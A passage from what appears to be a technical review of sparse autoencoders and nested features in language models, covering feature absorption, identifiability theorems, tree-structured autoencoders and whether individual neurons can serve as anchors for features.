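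Many autoencoders can do a crude version of this subtraction by removing a constant from every activation. In the example, removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the autoencoder recovers the child correctly. But this works only because every token in the example contains the parent. According to Dorrell's analysis, the best constant is zero when most tokens contain neither feature, at least when reconstruction is nearly perfect.

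Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on differences between paired texts without knowing which concepts changed. Their method looks for the explanation with the fewest changes per pair. Besides linearity, the main conditions for recovering individual concepts are:

- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there are no more of them than neurons.
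- For any two of these concepts, some pairs change the first and leave the second fixed.
- The amounts of change vary continuously.

Nested features can satisfy the second condition. A general sports article and a baseball article differ only in the child feature, baseball, while a finance article and a general sports article differ only in the parent feature, sports.

The third condition matters more than it may seem. Suppose that strengths are always 0 or 1, and that 90% of tokens contain neither feature, 7% only the parent and 3% both. If we pair tokens at random, pairs that differ in both features outnumber pairs that differ only in the child by about 13 to one. Treating parent-plus-child as a single concept, as the folded dictionary does, then gives the fewest changes per pair. Choosing pairs that match on the parent reverses this preference.

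We can also change the penalty to account for the tree. If we don't penalize a parent whose child is active, the true dictionary has a penalty of 1.0 per token, the same as the folded one. To break the tie, we can require the parent to be active whenever the child is. This rules out complete folding, in which the parent is inactive, but a child at (0.5, 1) with a parent strength of 0.5 still meets the requirement. The rule can therefore determine when the child is active without determining its direction.

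Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem for hierarchies has the same limit. It covers families of one parent and two children. If a family is common enough, the theorem guarantees that a sufficiently good dictionary contains, for each member, a feature active on nearly the same inputs, but it does not guarantee that the dictionary recovers the child's direction. That requires another assumption, such as the one in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) that the child-minus-parent difference is orthogonal to the parent.

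*Tree SAE* (2026) requires the parent to be active across the child's occurrences and also scores how well the two directions reconstruct the child concept. The score is the smaller of the concept vector's dot products with the child's direction and the parent's direction. If the concept's vector is (0.71, 0.71), the score is 0.71 whether the child's direction is (0, 1) or fully folded, so in this example only the activity requirement distinguishes the two cases. Any method of this kind also assumes that the tree is correct. If the child sometimes occurs without its parent, forcing the parent to be active adds the parent where it is absent.

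Outside labels are the most direct source. If people have marked which tokens contain the parent and which the child, we can subtract the average activation on parent-only tokens from the average on tokens with both. The labels must be accurate, and other features must be equally common in both groups. If most of the baseball examples came from American newspapers and most of the general ones did not, the difference would include a feature for American newspapers.

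Using labels without the subtraction does not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, which pulls some of an autoencoder's units toward known directions. For real data, these directions are the average activations of labeled classes. On embeddings of ImageNet photographs, 30 such anchors raised the average similarity between each class's direction and its best match in the dictionary from 0.52 to 0.85 for one type of autoencoder. But the test used the same class averages as the correct answers. In the two-feature example, the average for tokens labeled with the child is (1, 1), so anchoring would hold the child's unit at the folded direction, and this would count as a success in the test.

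### Knowing the directions is not enough

In a topic model with linearly independent topics, A and a document's expected frequencies determine its shares. Activations with more features than neurons offer no such guarantee, even if every direction is extreme and we know them all. Take four features in three dimensions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 1)
- d₂ = (−1, 0, 1)
- d₃ = (0, 1, 1)
- d₄ = (0, −1, 1)

The directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ point to the corners of a square, so none is a nonnegative combination of the others. But the activation (0, 0, 2) equals both d₁ + d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Both sums have two active features with strengths of 1, so we can't choose between them by counting active features or penalizing total strength. If we knew that no token had more than one active feature, the strengths would always be unique.

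*Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) recounts Donoho and Tanner's work on when nonnegativity alone makes feature strengths unique. Every combination of up to s features has unique strengths only if every set of s directions spans a face of the convex hull of the directions and the origin. For s = 1, this means that each direction must be extreme. The square fails for s = 2 because the line between opposite corners runs through the middle. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that uniqueness for all combinations of p features requires at least 2p + 1 neurons, so two active features need at least five.

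If we accept only explanations with at most k active features, a different condition is enough to make the explanation of each activation unique. Peng and colleagues require that no combination of up to 2k directions come close to canceling out. If an activation had two different explanations, subtracting one from the other would give a combination that cancels out exactly, which the condition rules out. The square fails this condition for k = 2 because d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄ = 0.

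This condition is hard to meet when directions are similar, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that high similarity is probably unavoidable in language models. Folding makes directions more similar. If a parent and two children have orthogonal directions, the folded children have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with the parent.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly trained the same type of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. After they matched the directions from different runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.81, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 40%. They prove that both directions and strengths are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate and the directions are distinct enough in the combinations that occur. The proof requires that,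 for every feature, some two tokens share that feature and no other, which is a weaker condition than having pure examples. A nested child cannot meet even this condition, because any two tokens that contain the child also share its parent.

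## What sparse autoencoders learn from nested features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation a into a list of strengths, one for each unit:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc).

The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

â = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction, and σ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring â close to a while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some autoencoders keep strengths at zero by penalizing total strength. Others, called TopK, keep only the k largest strengths for each token. An autoencoder usually has several times as many units as there are neurons. After training, researchers work out what a unit stands for from the tokens that activate it.

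A unit's encoder weights can point in a different direction from its decoder column. In the two-dimensional example, with the parent at (1, 0) and the child at (0, 1), a unit with encoder weights (1, −1) has strength 1 on a token with only the parent and 0 on a token with both. Its decoder direction can still be (1, 0), so the unit looks like a perfect parent feature even though it never activates when the child is present.

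### Absorption in the first-letter task

*A is for Absorption* gave the first systematic account of this failure and named it. Its toy model has four features with orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. Each feature has a strength of 1 when active. Feature 0 is active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four units recovered all of them.

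The researchers then allowed feature 1 to be active only when feature 0 was, keeping feature 1's frequency at 5%. One unit's direction became the sum of the directions of features 0 and 1, matching the parent-plus-child prediction. The unit for feature 0 kept the right direction but stopped activating when feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences. The autoencoder still recovered the two independent features.

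The researchers used spelling for a test on a real language model, because the nesting is certain there. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. They examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B model. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labeled activations and looked for the autoencoder unit most similar to it. No autoencoder's units identified first letters as well as the probes did.

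One autoencoder has a unit that activates on most words starting with S, but on "short" a different unit, specific to that word, activates instead. Setting the "short" unit to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other unit. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the unit's direction that lay along the S probe. The "short" unit was therefore supplying the information about the first letter.

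The cosine similarity between the "short" unit and the S probe is only 0.12, compared with 0.71 in the two-dimensional example, which assumes that parent and child are equally strong. If the child is t times as strong as the parent, the folded direction is (1, t), rescaled to length one. Its cosine with the parent is 1/√(1 + t²), and its strength is √(1 + t²) times the parent's. The product of these two numbers is always 1, because a fully folded unit supplies as much of the parent as the parent's own unit would have. The "short" unit's cosine with the probe is about a fifth of the main S unit's, and it activates about five times as strongly. This is what we would expect from complete folding if the child is about five times as strong as its parent, although it is only one word in one autoencoder.

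To measure how common absorption is, the researchers first found the unit or units that best identify each letter. A letter can have more than one even without absorption, such as separate units for "L" and "l". They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these units. Such a word counts as absorbed if one other unit affects the answer much more than the rest do and has a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

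Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in autoencoders with more units and in those with fewer active units per token. Both trends fit the explanation. A larger autoencoder has room for more units specific to single words, and each of these can absorb the letter. The measure probably underestimates the rates, because it misses words whose letter is split among several absorbing units and words on which the main unit activates weakly.

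### Coding a family by its parent or by its children

A family of features can also collapse in the opposite direction, with the children disappearing into the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive when this is the cheaper option. In their model, a parent has direction v, and child i has direction

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ,

where the directions v and rᵢ all have length one and are orthogonal to one another. The number α measures how much distinguishes a child from its family. An activation with k active children is the sum of their directions, so it contains kv. Its cost is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active unit. Two ways of coding it are:

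- **By its children.** Each child has a unit with direction uᵢ. The error is zero and the cost is λk.
- **By its parent.** One unit has direction v. The error is α²k and the cost is α²k + λ.

The parent gives a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children (k = 2) and 0.33 with four, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows.

Zhang and colleagues call coding by the parent "absorption", which is nearly the reverse of the term's meaning in *A is for Absorption*, where the parent's unit is inactive and the child's unit represents both features. That second meaning corresponds to coding by the children in *HiPACE*, because every uᵢ already contains v. The threshold doesn't apply to a word like "short", where only one child is active (k = 1). The child's unit then incurs a penalty of λ and leaves no error, so it gives a lower loss than the parent's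 unit for any λ.

A third dictionary could have separate units for the parent v and each residual rᵢ. Exact reconstruction then takes k + 1 active units, one more than coding by the children. Leaving out some of the residuals doesn't help, because one of the two simpler options always has an equal or lower loss. In this model, a penalty on the number of active units therefore never favors the dictionary that separates what the children share from what distinguishes them.

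Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold in 30 synthetic settings, and the predicted penalty was within about 5% of the observed one each time. This does little more than check the algebra, since the test compares the same two strategies. In a harder test, trained TopK autoencoders switched at about the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, and their dictionaries kept a parent unit alongside units for the residuals.

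To study real activations, the researchers used public autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". They measured how much better each dictionary matched the parent's direction than the children's. The theory predicts a smaller gap for families with a higher threshold. After controlling for family size, the rank correlation between threshold and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On held-out families, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Random groups of nouns did not reproduce the correlation.

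These correlations support the predicted ordering of families, but they don't show which units are active on a given token. The measure originally planned turned out to depend mostly on family size, and its replacement uses a different statistic at each layer. In a separate experiment, adding the parent's direction to layer 6 made the model favor the name of the parent category. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect, as we would expect if the child's direction contains the parent's.

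### An autoencoder that neither recovers nor merges

Both theories describe the dictionary that minimizes the training objective, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained autoencoders on 256 synthetic features with random directions in 64 dimensions. The features form 128 pairs, and in a fraction γ of the pairs, the second feature can be active only when the first is. Each active feature has a random strength between 1 and 2.

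An autoencoder recovers the dictionary if every feature has a unit of its own with a cosine of at least 0.95. It merges two features if some unit is almost exactly a positive combination of them and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each. Across ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, with 20 training runs each, no run recovered the dictionary and none merged any features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the autoencoders used far too many units. With 256 units and a penalty of 0.01, the results were:

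| Fraction of pairs nested | Average active features | Average active units | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 123 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 123 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 122 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 120 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 115 | 0.47 |

The autoencoder failed even in the first row, which has no nested features, so nesting can't be the main cause. The lower cosines in the last two rows are hard to interpret, because nesting a child also makes it 32 times rarer. Doubling the number of units helped more than any change to the penalty or the nesting, but even then only 3.6% of features had a matching unit. Longer training made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method, covering the full range of settings, also produced no recoveries or merges.

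The merge criterion is strict for these data. The strengths vary, and the parent can be as little as half as strong as the child, so folding can go no further than (0.5, 1) without causing reconstruction errors. If the two features are orthogonal, this direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the child, just under the limit of 0.9. A small positive overlap between the features would push it over. The strictness of the criterion is unlikely to explain the results in the table, since fewer than one feature per run had a unit with a cosine of 0.9 or more.

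When every pair is nested, about 7% of samples are pure examples, with exactly one active feature, which is always a parent. Each parent has about 140 pure examples in the training data, yet the autoencoders recovered almost none of the parents. The pure examples are not extreme, because so many random directions in 64 dimensions almost certainly surround the origin. The toy model in *A is for Absorption* was much easier, because its directions were orthogonal and an average of only 0.4 features were active. Its result shows what nesting does when an autoencoder would otherwise succeed.

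### Building the tree into the autoencoder

If the usual penalty favors folding, we can change the objective. A *Matryoshka autoencoder* has a small dictionary inside a larger one and must reconstruct activations both with the small one alone and with the whole. Zhang and colleagues argue that if this fixes one unit at the parent's direction, the only remaining choice is whether to add each residual. A residual unit adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α², so using it lowers the loss whenever λ is below α². The separate dictionary can then have the lowest loss, which it never had under the usual objective.

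*Tree SAE* goes further and gives each unit a place in a tree, using three mechanisms:

1. **A gate.** A child's strength becomes zero unless its parent is active.
2. **A loss for each level.** The autoencoder must reconstruct the activation from the top level alone, then from the top two levels together, and so on. Training minimizes the sum of these errors.
3. **Reallocation.** From time to time, the training procedure moves inactive children to parents that have accumulated large errors.

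The gate alone would still allow a partly folded child, but the loss discourages it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose 30% of the parent's tokens also contain the child, and the tree has one parent unit and one child unit. Without a constant term, total error is lowest when the parent direction is (0.98, 0.20) and the child direction is (−0.20, 0.98). The child direction then has a cosine of 0.98 with the true one, compared with 0.71 after complete folding. The parent direction includes a little of the child because the top level has to approximate tokens with and without the child on its own. In general, the parent direction tilts by an angle θ with tan 2θ = q/(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the parent's tokens that contain the child. At q = 0.05, the tilt is only 1.5 degrees.

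Finding the right tree is a separate problem. Earlier methods looked for pairs in which one unit is active whenever the other is, but *Tree SAE* shows that such pairs can have unrelated meanings. One unit with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens and looked like the parent of many other units. Another unit, which responded to words about time such as "today" and "morning", looked like the parent of a unit that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time unit was also very weakly active on those words.

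In tests with an average of 80 active units per token, the tree-structured autoencoder matched or outperformed TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and reconstruction. It also found many more parent–child pairs that passed the paper's tests of joint activity and similar direction. But its gate and loss encourage both properties, which gives it an advantage in that comparison.

### When separate training runs must agree

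Another way to judge a dictionary is to ask whether a second training run would find the same one. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders must have nearly the same directions and strengths if both meet four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** Both reconstruct almost every activation with little error.
- **Distinct directions.** Take all the units active on either of two tokens. The squared length of any weighted sum of their directions is within a fraction δ of the sum of the squared weights.
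- **Varied combinations.** For every unit, some pairs of tokens share that unit and no other. For any two units, some pairs of tokens have one unit each and none in common.
- **Varied strengths.** For each set of units that occurs together, the strengths vary freely over some range.

A nested child fails the first part of the third condition. It also fails the second part, because a token with the child also contains the parent, which it shares with any other token that contains the parent.

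But the conditions apply to the autoencoder's units, and a folded dictionary can satisfy the third one. Tokens with only the parent activate the parent's unit, and tokens with both features activate only the folded unit. Two training runs could therefore produce the same folded dictionary, so a match between them would not show that either had found the original features. Folding works if the parent's strength is always the same multiple of the child's when both are present. If the ratio varies, exact reconstruction usually requires the parent's unit as well, and the units are nested again. Folding also weakens the guarantee by making the directions less distinct. For two orthogonal features of equal strength, it raises δ from 0 to 0.71.

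Nelson and colleagues tested their improvements on synthetic data with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. Standard TopK autoencoders from different runs had an average cosine of 0.61 after matching. A version with negative strengths, a penalty for similar directions and a more powerful encoder reached 0.999, and its sets of active units overlapped by 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same version reached a cosine of only 0.80 and an overlap of 38%, slightly worse than the standard autoencoder. Allowing negative strengths without the other two changes worked better there, with an overlap of 63%.

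The synthetic features were independent of one another, so nesting could partly explain the difference. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### How often one feature is active alone

Reported counts of active units are far above one. The *A is for Absorption* examples come from autoencoders with averages of 59 and 105 active units per token. *Tree SAE* uses averages of 32 and 80, and Nelson and colleagues use exactly 40.

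These numbers are mostly design choices. A TopK autoencoder with k = 40 normally activates 40 units on every token, so it could not identify a pure example even if one existed. In Gemma Scope, the units that best identified first letters came from autoencoders with about 25 to 50 active units in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, which is some indirect evidence that large counts are appropriate. If 40 features were active on average and each occurred independently, the chance that a token had exactly one would be about 2 in 10 quadrillion. Real features are not independent, but pure tokens are probably very rare.

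This is a problem for methods that search for pure examples, and for theories that rely on them. Dorrell's result on stable dictionaries covers features that each occur alone at least once. Nelson and colleagues' theorem needs only pairs of tokens that share exactly one feature. If each token had 40 of 4,096 features at random, about 27% of pairs would meet this condition. Conditions on pairs are therefore much more realistic for most features, though not for a nested child.

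### Neurons as anchors

The other possible shortcut is an anchor neuron, which only one feature uses. The best evidence concerns the hidden units of a language model's MLP layers, which is what "neuron" usually means. Each of these neurons adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the *residual stream*, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Most of the autoencoders above decompose the residual stream, where a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own.

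In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons can be understood individually. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

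A neuron with one main effect is not necessarily an anchor. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron that adds the name "John" to the model's output both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. If each fact is a feature, two features share this neuron. The study found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. This is weak evidence about nested features, because a parent and its child are related.

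Cammarata also describes how image models divide up concepts. A small network may have one neuron for cars of many kinds, while a larger one has neurons for specific cars. The general car neuron represents a single concept, but whether it is an anchor depends on how we define the features. If the feature for taxis includes everything that taxis share with other cars, it also uses the car neuron, so that neuron is not an anchor. If the feature includes only what distinguishes taxis, the neuron can be an anchor for cars in general. This is the same choice as between the full baseball topic and its residual.

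Weak activations are another difficulty, because an anchor should not activate for any other feature. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to related people and to MAGA hats. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much such activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts on each token increased prediction loss by only 2.9%. It may therefore be reasonable to ignore weak activations and look for near-anchors, as Ding did for words.

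Even so, each token needs many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token across all its layers, or 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5%. If a token has only dozens of features at each layer, most of these features must use many neurons. They could still have anchors, because each feature needs only one neuron of its own.

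An anchor also doesn't have to be a good detector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen to detect harmful text were usually worse at it than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A neuron that missed most harmful text could still be an anchor if it responded only to harmful text, just as "401k" can be an anchor word for personal finance even though most finance articles never mention it.

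Autoencoder experiments show directly that a child's unit can absorb its parent, both in toy data and in the spelling task. The idea that anchor neurons could undo this comes only from the analogy with topics. If we treat each pole as a separate neuron, no activation is negative, so subtracting a parent from its child must stop when some neuron reaches zero. An anchor-word algorithm would then return the residual child, if every feature had an anchor neuron and there were at least as many neurons as features. Testing this would require measuring how strongly each neuron responds to a parent with and without its children, rather than counting the features it responds to.
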